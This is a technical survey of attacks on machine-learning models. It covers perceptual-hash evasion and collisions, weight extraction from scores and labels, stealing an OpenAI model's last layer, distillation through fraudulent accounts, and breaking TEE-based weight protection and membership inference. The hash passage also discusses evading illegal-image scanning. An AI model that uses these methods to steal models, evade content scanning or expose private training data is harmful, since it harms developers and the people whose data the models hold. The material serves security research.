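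Researchers disagree about how well such functions resist evasion. In 2022, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye proposed one black-box and two white-box attacks and concluded that existing on-device scanning systems were not robust. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash significantly robust, even though its attacker sees the full hash after every query. In July 2026, Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues used a language model to help design query attacks in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*.

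Black-box attacks in this field often assume unlimited queries. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for unaltered images that share a hash. With an ideal 96-bit hash, a collision would become likely after about 2^48 images, or 281 trillion. Among photos of faces, they found several NeuralHash collisions after 2^16, or 65,536. PhotoDNA produced near-matches after roughly 25,000 to 131,000 images, depending on how close a match had to be. Apple reproduced all of the NeuralHash results. The method requires no knowledge of how either function works, but it requires unlimited use of them, which the researchers had because they ran NeuralHash from an iPhone's files and PhotoDNA from leaked code. At 20 milliseconds per image, computing 65,536 hashes takes about 22 minutes.

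*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) gave the first public description of PhotoDNA's inner workings in March 2026, 17 years after PhotoDNA was introduced. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, the paper's reconstruction produces the same hashes as PhotoDNA across large datasets, and Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version now in use. NeuralHash lasted less than a year. Secrecy probably explains part of the difference, but NeuralHash is also a neural network, so anyone who extracts it can use standard gradient attacks. PhotoDNA uses conventional image processing, and researchers had to work out its formulas before they could attack it.

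Server-side matching makes testing much more dangerous for the attacker. A platform has no reason to return the hash, so someone who uploads an altered illegal image learns at most whether the platform blocked it. Each match may also lead to a police report, which makes c_flagged very large. Someone with an extracted or leaked copy of the hash function can check how far the hash has moved after every change, and upload nothing until the image is finished.

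## Copying a model through its answers

Anyone who has a model's file can copy it in seconds without querying the model, and the copy gives the same answers as the original. An attacker without the file can train their own model to imitate the target's answers, or use those answers to work out its weights. Imitation takes few resources and works on models of any size, but the result only resembles the original. Recovering the weights can produce a nearly perfect copy, but so far only of small networks.

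### Training on the answers

To imitate a model, an attacker collects inputs, queries the model with them, and trains a new model on the answers as if they were correct labels. Scores help more than labels. If the answer for a photo is "70% wolf, 28% husky", the new model also learns that the photo looks like a husky, which the label "wolf" leaves out.

The attacker doesn't need the developer's training data. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, queried image classifiers with random photos from other collections and used the answers to train imitations that performed well. They made a reasonable imitation of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. Sealing a phone doesn't prevent this, since its owner can still collect the model's answers.

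Accuracy alone doesn't show how good a copy is. If the target and the imitation are each right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on 20% of inputs. Qaiss and colleagues found that a network can nearly match the target's accuracy and still be a poor surrogate for it, which matters to an attacker who plans to use the imitation that way.

An imitation also misses behavior that the attacker's queries never trigger, such as a spam filter letting through any message that contains a secret password, while a copy of the weights file includes that behavior.

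### Reading weights from scores

Weight recovery works best on networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's score is therefore made of straight pieces, and it bends wherever a neuron switches on or off.

Take a network with inputs u and v, two neurons in its hidden layer, and score s:

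- h₁ = max(0, 2u − v − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, u + v − 6)
- s = 3h₁ − 2h₂ + 1

The attacker knows the layout but none of the numbers, and recovers them in four steps.

With v fixed at 1, the score is 1 at u = 0 and u = 0.5, 4 at u = 1.5, and 7 at u = 2. The first two points lie on a flat line and the last two on a line with slope 6. The lines meet in a bend at u = 1, so a neuron switches there.

**The attacker reads off the weights up to scale.** At that bend, the slope changes by 6 along u and by 3 along v, so u's weight is twice the size of v's. If the attacker raises both inputs together, the slope changes by 3. Weights with the same sign would have given 9, so the signs are opposite, and the weights are proportional to (2, −1) or (−2, 1). The neuron's total is zero at the bend, which gives a constant of −1 or +1 respectively. The scale doesn't matter, because doubling a neuron's weights and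 constant and halving its effect on the next layer leaves every answer the same.

**Finding the sign.** The bend doesn't show which side the neuron is active on. The slope could rise from 0 to 6 because the neuron switches on as u increases, or because a neuron contributing −6 switches off while the rest of the network contributes 6 on both sides. To find out which, the attacker moves in a direction that leaves the other neuron's total unchanged, such as raising u and lowering v by the same amount. At (1.1, 0.9) the score is 1.9, while at (0.9, 1.1) it is still 1. The neuron is therefore active on the first side, so its weights are (2, −1) and its constant is −1.

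Once the attacker also has the other neuron, they can peel off the layer by calculating h₁ and h₂ for any input and treating them as the inputs to the next layer. In this example, only the output layer remains. The scores at (0, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 5) are 1, 7 and −3, which give the constant 1 and the output weights 3 and −2. In a deeper network, the attacker repeats the process for each layer.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced this approach in 2020, treating the weights like the secret key of a cipher. Their method found each neuron's weights up to sign with a manageable number of queries, but finding the signs could take exponential time. In deeper layers, the direction used above often doesn't exist, and a layer with 256 neurons has 2^256 possible combinations of signs. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues solved this problem by moving to each side of many bends and comparing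 how much the scores changed, since the change is usually larger on the side where the neuron is active.

These attacks use the network's raw scores, before it turns them into probabilities, at 64-bit precision. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) extends the attacks to deeper networks, still using raw scores.

### Finding the same bends from labels

An attacker who sees only labels, not scores, can still find the boundary where the label changes. Like the score, that boundary bends where a neuron switches on or off.

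Suppose the example network returns "yes" when s is positive and "no" otherwise. The boundary is the line u + v = 6.5 where h₁ is off and 4u − 5v = −10 where h₁ is on. It bends where the two lines meet, at (2.5, 4). At that point 2u − v − 1 = 0, so the attacker has found a point where h₁ switches without seeing a score. One point doesn't determine the neuron's switching line, but a second bend caused by the same neuron would. This network has only one such bend, while larger networks have many.

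*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first label-only attack of this general kind. The computation it needs grows as n × 2^(n² + n + k) for a network with n neurons in k hidden layers. With two hidden layers, this formula gives about 17 million for four neurons and a 35-digit number for ten.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, replaced this with an attack that they argued requires work growing only as a fixed power of the network's size. The attack follows the boundary to a bend, measures the boundary's direction on both sides, and groups together the bends caused by the same neuron. To determine a neuron's sign, it moves along the boundary in both directions from each bend until a neuron in a later layer switches.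 The switch usually, but not always, happens sooner on the side where the original neuron is active, so the attack takes a vote over 100 to 1,000 bends.

Measuring the directions takes many queries because the attacker must search for the boundary separately along each input. On a network with 64 inputs, a later experiment used about 20.6 million queries to collect 3,000 bends, or nearly 6,900 per bend. This is close to the roughly 6,400 queries needed to measure two directions along 64 inputs with about 50 halvings per search.

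Carlini and colleagues reported extracting a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters (weights and constants). However, their test used the true weights to calculate the boundary's directions and skipped grouping the bends. Grouping 100,000 bends for the first layer alone would have taken about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, according to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The experiment supports the geometry behind the attack, but it doesn't show that someone with only labels could have copied the network.

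Chen and colleagues cut the grouping time to a few hours by comparing only the boundary directions on either side of each bend. The difference between those directions depends mostly on the weights of the neuron that switched, so the differences are nearly parallel for bends from the same neuron.

### Neurons that almost never switch off

A neuron that never switches produces no bend. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that this undermines the claim that label-only extraction is efficient. The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it outputs zero, but one that is always on affects every later layer, and leaving it out introduces errors that can stop the attack.

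Researchers trained 20-layer networks, with 256 neurons per hidden layer, to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. In each layer, they looked for the neurons that switched between on and off least often when the inputs were random noise. For these neurons, the probability of finding the rarer state fell exponentially with depth. They also found that the number of bends an attacker collects for a neuron, meaning points where its switching changes the slope of the network's output, is proportional to how often it switches. If a neuron is off for only one input in a billion, an attacker who tries a million inputs probably won't find where it switches.

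The evidence is strong for this kind of search, but it doesn't prove that every label-only attack takes exponential effort. Ito and colleagues propose a way around the problem, called cross-layer extraction. If h₁ in the example were always on, it would equal 2u − v − 1 everywhere and contribute 6u − 3v − 3 to the score. The attacker can fold this contribution into the next layer and recover the combined weights from bends there. The copy gives the right answers as long as h₁ stays on.

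Carlini and colleagues later updated their paper with a complete label-only extraction that didn't use the true weights. But they built the target network specially, with 32 input values and three hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Its hidden weights were mathematically independent in a way that makes signs easier to recover. Each neuron was also on for about half of the inputs, so the extraction doesn't resolve the objection about neurons that rarely switch.

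*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes that update and presents an extraction from networks trained on real data. Its main advance is a way to determine signs without further queries. On the active side of a bend, the boundary's direction includes the neuron's own weights, so it tends to line up with them. In the example, the cosine similarity between h₁'s weights and the boundary's direction is 0.91 on the active side and 0.32 on the other. A single bend can indicate the wrong sign, so the attack combines many.

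With 50 bends per neuron, this method got 506 of 510 signs right on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. The older walking method got 337 right, even though the researchers let it use the true weights to detect when neurons switched.

The complete attack recovered networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. It missed only neurons that were active for at most 1% of inputs, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figures don't measure how closely the copies match the originals on real pictures. None of these networks had an always-active neuron, and Ito and colleagues didn't test cross-layer extraction on a network that had one.

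### Two billion queries for 2,572 parameters

Chen and colleagues attacked a modern, ReLU-based version of LeNet-5, an image classifier from 1998. Its first part is convolutional, meaning it slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. Each kernel stays the same at every position, so an attacker can use bends from all over the image to work out the same few weights.

Using only labels, the attack recovered this part in 12.65 hours with about 2.1 billion (2^30.96) queries. The largest error in any parameter was about one part in 100 billion. The first layer has 156 parameters (6 kernels of 5 by 5 weights, plus 6 constants), and the second has 2,416 (16 sets of 6 such kernels, plus 16 constants). That makes 2,572 parameters in total, or about 812,000 queries per parameter.

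The table compares this result with an earlier attack that used LeNet-5's raw scores, and with two of the digit classifiers that Ito and colleagues extracted. The last column shows how long the queries would take on a phone at 20 milliseconds each, although such small networks would normally run faster.

| Target | Answers | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter | Time at 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
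| LeNet-5, convolutional part | Raw scores | 2,572 | 164 million | 64,000 | 38 days |
| LeNet-5, convolutional part | Labels | 2,572 | 2.1 billion | 812,000 | 1.3 years |
| Four hidden layers of 16 | Labels | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 393,000 | 3.4 years |
| Six hidden layers of 16 | Labels | 14,090 | 106 billion | 7.5 million | 67 years |

On LeNet-5, the attack used about 13 times as many queries when it saw only labels. Depth had an even larger effect in the last two rows, where two extra layers added only 4% more parameters but took 20 times as many queries, because the researchers collected 400,000 bends instead of 20,000.

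The attack could finish in 12.65 hours only because the researchers' own computer answered about 46,000 queries per second. On a server that charges a dollar per thousand queries, it would cost about $2.1 million. It would also recover only about 4% of the parameters in the usual LeNet-5, which has about 59,000 more in its fully connected layers.

Phone models are much larger. MobileNetV2, the public model that Huang and Chen used to build their test targets, has about 3.4 million parameters in its standard version. At LeNet-5's rate, copying it would take 2.8 trillion queries, or about 1,750 years on one phone. That estimate is probably too low, because MobileNetV2 has more than 50 layers and the number of queries needed seems to rise steeply with depth. Errors from early layers also carry over into later ones. When Chen and colleagues attacked deeper layers of a fully connected network,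 they used the true weights of the earlier layers, because the available method for determining signs had made mistakes.

These attacks also assume that the attacker can submit any number as an input and that the model calculates with high precision. A camera app may accept only whole-number color values. Rounding in a quantized model can turn the straight pieces into tiny steps, which makes it much harder to find where a neuron switches. Many newer models use activation functions other than ReLU. Researchers have begun to extend the attacks to some of these functions, but mostly for cases where the attacker sees the model's raw scores.

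Query counts may still fall a long way. With ten possible labels and 32 bits for each of the 2,572 parameters, the counting argument used earlier gives a minimum of about 25,000 queries. The attack used more than 80,000 times as many, though a practical attack may never get close to the minimum.

### Working out the architecture as well

Most of these attacks assume the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how many neurons are in each. Keeping this secret offers little protection against an attacker who can already recover the weights.

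*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover fully connected networks from their raw scores by trying one layer size after another. If the guess is too large, the next layer's weights end in zeros. For example, if the attacker guessed four neurons for the example's hidden layer, the output weights would come back as (3, −2, 0, 0), and the two zeros would show that the layer has only two neurons. If the guess is too small, the attacker finds out when trying to determine the signs, because the score changes on both sides of a bend instead of only one.

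Convolutional networks have more settings to discover, but an attacker can work them out from the weights. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this by checking which inputs affect each neuron. If only a 5-by-5 patch of the image has nonzero weights, the kernel is 5 by 5. The distance between neighboring patches shows how far the kernel moves at each step, and repeated sets of weights show how many kernels there are. Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested, from either raw scores or labels, with only a few additional queries.

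Neither result makes the underlying attack practical on larger models.

### The last layer of a language model

Language models are far too large to recover in full this way, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheap attack that recovered one layer of a commercial model.

A language model writes by choosing among tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its last step, it multiplies a list of hidden numbers by a matrix of weights to get one score for each token. If there are 1,024 hidden numbers and 50,000 tokens, every list of 50,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 patterns. An attacker who collects more than 1,024 complete lists can count the independent patterns to learn how many hidden numbers there are. The attacker can also use the patterns to recover the matrix, except for an unknown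 linear mixing of the hidden numbers.

OpenAI's service returned the scores of only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers could raise different tokens' scores in turn so that each token appeared in the results, then subtract the amount they had added.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. It estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. Ada's last layer has about 51 million weights, nearly 20,000 times as many as the convolutional part of LeNet-5. The attack was still cheap because the last layer is a single multiplication, with no neurons switching on or off, and the researchers could see its results almost directly. OpenAI and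 Google changed their services after the researchers reported the problem. The attack didn't reveal the earlier layers, so it didn't provide a working copy of either model.

### Imitation through thousands of accounts

A company can copy a competitor's model without its weights by training on the model's answers, a method called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

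| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

The counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies. Anthropic said that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing these requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The campaigns show that a service can log every query and still fail to stop millions of them, at least for a while.

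Google's threat intelligence group reported a smaller campaign the same month, in which someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its reasoning. Reasoning is valuable to someone copying a model because it shows the steps toward an answer, but many services show only a summary of it.

An imitation model's gains depend on its training data. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had mostly learned its style. On tasks the answers hardly covered, the imitations closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

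Training on a model's reasoning can transfer much more. In January 2025, DeepSeek openly trained a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, and R1 solved 79.8%.

DeepSeek started from a capable model that Alibaba had already trained and published. An imitator needs such a model and the computing power to train it further, and the result may still fall short on subjects that the collected answers didn't cover. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough hardware to run the model, and gets all of its abilities, including ones that an imitator might not think to ask about.

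## Hiding part of the model in secure hardware

A developer who wants to run a model on users' phones but keep its weights secret can try to limit attackers to black-box rather than white-box access. Many phones have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose code and memory the phone's owner can't read. If the whole model runs there and only the answer comes out, the owner can only query it.

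The main obstacle is speed, because a TEE normally can't use the graphics processor (GPU), which does neural-network arithmetic much faster than the main processor. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, cite a slowdown of up to 50 times. On their own desktop computer, ResNet18 classified 289 images per second on the GPU and 7.7 in the TEE, while the larger VGG16 dropped from 103 to 1.6. They give 30 per second as the minimum for real-time use.

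The slowdown affects attackers too, but not enough to stop them. At 7.7 images per second, a query takes 130 milliseconds instead of the 20 assumed so far, so 10,000 queries take 22 minutes instead of three.

### Five ways to divide a model

To recover most of the speed, researchers have proposed keeping only the sensitive part of a model in the TEE and running the rest on the GPU. The phone's owner can read everything on the GPU, so this works only if the exposed part reveals little more than the model's answers do. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 such designs, set aside five that didn't fit their assumptions, sorted the other ten into five types and attacked one of each.

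Their attacker takes advantage of the fact that most developers start from a public model:

1. Work out the architecture and find a public model with the same or an equivalent one.
2. Copy the exposed weights into the public model, leaving the public weights wherever the TEE hides the real ones.
3. Query the protected model with a few images, and train the combined model on the labels that come back.

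If the TEE hides only the last layer, for example, the attacker already has the exact weights of every other layer and needs queries only to learn the last one.

One of the five designs, ShadowNet, takes an extra step to break. It exposes the filters (the sets of weights in the convolutional layers) but adds large random masks to them and shuffles their order. The GPU also receives the masks, mixed in with the filters, so that the TEE can later subtract their effect. The attacker takes every pair of filters and subtracts one from the other. If both contain the same mask, the mask cancels out and only small numbers remain. The attacker then compares the unmasked filters with the public model and puts more than 95% of them back in the right position.

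The table shows how well the attacks worked. Stealing accuracy is the share of test images that the attacker's copy classifies correctly. Membership accuracy is the share of records that the attacker correctly identifies as training data or other data. The averages cover 12 combinations of three architectures and four image collections, and are scaled so that full shielding equals 1.

| What the TEE hides | Stealing accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Average stealing accuracy | Average membership accuracy |
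|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91% | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| The last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.55% | 3.92× | 1.28× |
| The first four layers (Serdab) | 93.94% | 4.03× | 1.34× |
| The largest 1% of weights and the ReLU steps (Magnitude) | 89.92% | 3.91× | 1.25× |
| A random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 92.61% | 3.76× | 1.16× |
| The ReLU steps, with other layers scrambled (ShadowNet) | 91.58% | 4.28× | 1.39× |
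| Everything | 19.88% | 1.00× | 1.00× |

An attacker can do nearly as well against the partial schemes as with the whole file. Hiding more layers helps, but four of the schemes had to move an average of 82–95% of the model's computation into the TEE before stealing accuracy fell to the level of full shielding. ShadowNet has no setting for how much to hide. The amount needed also varied unpredictably. When the TEE hid AlexNet's layers starting from the last one, it had to hide all of them for CIFAR-10 but only 39% of the computation for STL10, another collection of photos in ten classes. A developer would therefore have to run the attacks on each new model to find out how much to hide.

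### How strong was the black-box attacker?

The ratios in the table depend on how well an attacker does against full shielding, and Zhang and colleagues tightly limited that attacker. The attacker saw only labels and could make queries equal to less than 1% of the training data, which is fewer than 500 queries for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Even at 130 milliseconds each, those queries take about a minute, and someone who owns the phone holding the shielded model has no reason to stop at 500.

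The label-only assumption has some support. Zhang and colleagues checked three popular Android apps for each of eight tasks (about 20 different apps, since some appear under several tasks) and found that all of them returned only labels. A developer who uses a TEE can also enforce label-only output by keeping the scores inside it.

A better black-box attack would shrink the ratio quickly. On ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, stealing accuracy is 4.8 times as high with no shielding as with full shielding. That ratio would fall to 1.6 if the black-box attacker's copy reached 60% accuracy, and to 1.2 if it reached 80%. Zhang and colleagues tried up to 30,000 queries, which would take about 65 minutes in the TEE, but only to compare full shielding with their own defense, not with the five partial schemes. An attacker also needs images to send, though *Knockoff Nets* showed that random photos can be enough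 to train an imitation.

A later experiment suggests that the public model and the training method matter a lot. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, also gave their black-box attacker about 1% of the task's data. On CIFAR-100, this attacker's copy reached 68.44%, compared with 90.44% for an attacker with the weights, a ratio of 1.3. Zhang and colleagues report 15.41% and 81.63% for ResNet18 on the same images, a ratio of 5.3. The two results aren't directly comparable because the 2026 experiment used a different architecture, the vision transformer ViT-Base. Still, having the weights can give a much smaller advantage than fourfold, even over an attacker with few queries.

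This means full shielding probably protects less than the table suggests. The partial schemes still protect little, since their results are close to those of unshielded models whatever the black-box attacker can do.

The membership results have a similar problem. Half of the test records came from the training data, so guessing gives 50%, and full shielding scored exactly 50.00% in all 12 cases. This follows from the setup. The attacker didn't test the protected model directly but examined a copy, which started from a public model that contained no information about the private data. (Other label-only attacks query the protected model about each record.)

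Even a very simple attack would do better. The ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 for this test classified 99.99% of its training images correctly but only 61.69% of new ones. An attacker who knows each image's true label could guess "training image" when the model classifies it correctly and "new image" when it doesn't. These guesses would be right for 99.99% of training images and 38.31% of the others, or 69% overall, with one query per image. The same calculation for all 12 models gives an average of 61%, compared with 70% for the attack on unshielded models and 58% for the attack on SOTER. Measured against this simple attack, the average advantage of having the weights falls from 1.39 times to about 1.14.

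Zhang and colleagues also used each stolen copy to make adversarial examples. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, these fooled the original model 100% of the time when the attacker had the weights and 9.12% of the time under full shielding. The lower figure covers only attacks transferred from a poor copy, but an attacker can also query the shielded model directly. RayS, which does this and needs only the labels the model returns, would typically fool an ImageNet classifier in about 43 seconds at 130 milliseconds per query.

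### Training the secret part separately

According to Zhang and colleagues, the partial schemes fail because the developer first trains the whole model on private data, which changes weights everywhere, and only then decides which ones to hide. Their design, TEESlice, reverses this order. It leaves a public model unchanged and adds small trained pieces, called slices, that connect its layers. The slices run in the TEE and the public model's large multiplications run on the GPU, so an attacker who reads the GPU's memory finds only weights that were already public.

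The data passing between the two parts also needs protection, so the TEE adds a random mask to each number before sending it to the GPU. Suppose the TEE needs to multiply 5 by a public weight of 3. It adds a mask of 40 and sends 45. The GPU returns 135, and the TEE subtracts 3 × 40 = 120 to get 15. The TEE must have the 120 in advance, and each mask is safe to use only once.

Against the same weak attacker, TEESlice reduced average stealing accuracy to 1.23 times that of full shielding, and membership accuracy to 1.00 times. When the attacker could make more queries, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in stealing accuracy between TEESlice and full shielding. On ResNet18's CIFAR-10 task, TEESlice processed 64 images per second, eight times as many as full shielding but less than a quarter as many as the unprotected model. Classification accuracy fell from 95.47% to 93.65%.

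The paper's reviewers worried that a heavily used device could run out of masks. Zhang and colleagues reply that the device could request more from the developer. This would limit queries but also reduce offline use, as would Atrey and colleagues' idea of keeping a model's last step on a server.

### Scrambling a language model's weights

Full shielding is even less practical for language models. Secure memory on phones and similar devices is often limited to about 128 megabytes, while a model with seven billion parameters takes several gigabytes. Xiong and colleagues (2025) report in *LoRO* that running language models entirely in a TEE took 112 times as long as running them unprotected.

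Many designs therefore send all the large multiplications to the GPU but scramble the weights first. The GPU multiplies by the scrambled weights, and the TEE undoes the effect on the result. This saves time only if undoing it takes much less work than the multiplication, so the scrambling has to be simple. A common method multiplies each column of a layer's table of weights by its own secret number and shuffles the columns.

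*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called ArrowMatch that defeats this method. Suppose a public model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and private training changes the first to (3.1, 3.9). The TEE multiplies that column by 5 and releases (15.5, 19.5) in a position unknown to the attacker. The released column has a cosine similarity of 0.9996 with (3, 4) and 0.03 with (4, −3), so the attacker can tell that it came from the first column. Scaling changes a column's length but not its direction, and training barely changed the direction. After matching all the columns, the attacker uses labels from a few queries to correct their lengths.

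The same paper proposed a defense called ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret direction to each column. This changes the directions of the released columns, so ArrowMatch fails.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak by finding the secret direction, in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026). If that direction were (0, 0, 1), for example, the masks would change only the third number in each column. An attacker could notice that this number varies far more than the others, ignore it and match the columns on the first two. The real direction can point anywhere, but a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the direction in which the columns vary most.

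The attack makes no queries to the protected model. It matched 99.92–100% of columns correctly on six models, and three recovered classifiers gave the same answers as the originals 94.39–99.54% of the time. The attack took about 12 seconds on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters.

The attacker needs the exact public model the developer started from. When Liu and colleagues used a separately trained model instead of the right version of GPT-2, only 0.09% of columns matched. Keeping the public model's name secret would help little, though, because an attacker can try several candidates and see which one produces clear matches.

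Wang and colleagues had argued that ArrowCloak was secure because undoing it meant solving "learning with errors," a problem that much of modern cryptography assumes is hard. But they showed only that ArrowCloak's equations could be written in the form of that problem, and easy problems can often be written as special cases of hard ones. A proof of security would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors.

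A developer could strengthen ArrowCloak by adding more secret directions. With 512 of them in BERT's 768-dimensional layers, the recovered model agreed with the original only 48.05% of the time. But the TEE would then need about as much arithmetic to remove the masks as to do the protected multiplications itself. With 256 directions, the TEE would do half that arithmetic, but the recovered model would still agree with the original 74.43% of the time.

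Some designs also reuse secrets in the masks on the data. They store a small set of random vectors in advance and mix them in new proportions for each query. All mixtures of two vectors in three-dimensional space, for example, lie on one plane. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) uses this regularity to recover the secret column order in designs like TransLinkGuard.

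### One attack on five schemes

Zhou and colleagues showed in September 2026 that many scrambling methods combine the same four operations: shuffling columns, scaling them, changing a few scattered weights, and adding a mask that affects only a few directions. Their attack, Collapse, works against all four together. The table gives the average accuracy of the stolen copies over ten combinations of models and tasks, mostly language tasks.

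| Protection | Scrambling | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 91.11% |
| NNSplitter | Changes a few weights | 90.54% |
| LoRO | Masks a few directions | 90.63% |
| TSQP | Scales columns | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles columns | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | Scales, masks and shuffles | 90.33% |
| Combined form | All four operations | 89.97% |
| Full shielding | Hides everything | 62.51% |

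The attacker knows the public model, has up to 1% as much labeled data as the developer trained on, and records several scrambled versions of the same weights. The last condition is easy to meet because developers change the scrambling regularly to stop attackers from building up observations of one version. But changing it can also help the attacker, because if each version hides a different two of 768 directions, the attacker can recover from one version what another hides.

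As in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the black-box attacker is probably weaker than it could have been. After training on up to about 670 labeled examples, one copy classified sentences as positive or negative with only 51.17% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But Collapse comes within about a percentage point of the unprotected models, so the scrambling fails even if the figure for full shielding is too low.

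Zhou and colleagues propose a repair that blends columns together, and rows too, so that a released column no longer corresponds to a single original one. Against Collapse, the repair reduced the stolen copies' average accuracy to the level under full shielding, although individual results ranged from 0.78 to 1.31 times that level. They didn't adapt the attack to the repair and don't claim that it is secure in general. A different attack might do better, as happened with LoRO. Xiong and colleagues had reported a stealing accuracy of 0.94 times the black-box level, but Collapse reached 1.45 times.

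In a prototype, the repair took about as long to run as ArrowCloak. One of BERT's 12 blocks took 903 milliseconds, of which the GPU's multiplications took only five. Most of the rest was spent moving data between the TEE and the GPU and undoing the scrambling. An optimized system should be faster, but a fast GPU helps little if the TEE has to process every result.

TEESlice's approach should also work for language models, since developers often adapt them by training small add-ons called adapters and leaving the public model unchanged. However, *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping every adapter in the TEE caused excessive communication delays. It shields only the adapters that seem most useful to a thief, which again leaves some privately trained weights exposed. *TZ-LLM* uses the TEE built into Arm phone processors, where keeping the model's parameters ready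 in secure memory speeds up answers but uses more of that memory. GPUs with their own secure hardware would avoid much of this conflict, but so far they are mostly in servers.

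## Telling whether a record was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. If every patient in a medical model's training data had the same disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. These attacks need few queries, so limiting queries does little to stop them. Having the weights could still help the attacker, because they might contain information that the model's scores don't reveal. If the app displays only a label, the weights also let the attacker get the scores.

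### From a loss threshold to LiRA

Training lowers a model's loss on the training records, so the loss tends to be lower on them than on new records. In the simplest attack, the attacker picks a threshold and guesses that a record was in the training data if its loss is below it. With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker would guess that a record was in the training data if the model gave its correct class a score of 95% (a loss of 0.05), but not if the score was 80% (a loss of 0.22).

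The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members flagged by mistake. Flagging records at random gives equal rates. An attack is useful against individuals only if it raises few false alarms, so researchers usually report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, 0.1% or lower. By this measure, the loss threshold does no better than flagging at random. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) reports that it caught 0.97–1.00% of members at a 1% false positive rate on three datasets. It fails because a model has a low loss on easy records whether or not it trained on them.

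The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), from 2022, takes each record's difficulty into account. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, describe how it works:

1. Train many reference models (256 in their tests) on data like the developer's, half of them with the record and half without.
2. Query each one with the record and convert the probability p of the correct class into φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), the same step that recovered s from the spam filter.
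3. Fit one bell curve to the values of φ from models that trained on the record, and another to the rest.
4. Query the target and divide the height of the first curve at the target's φ by the height of the second. A high ratio means "member."

Suppose the target gives two photos a score of 99%, so φ is 4.6 for both. For an unusual photo, φ averages 5 in models that trained on it and 2 in models that didn't. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is about 27, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy photo with averages of 5 and 4.5, the ratio is 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way.

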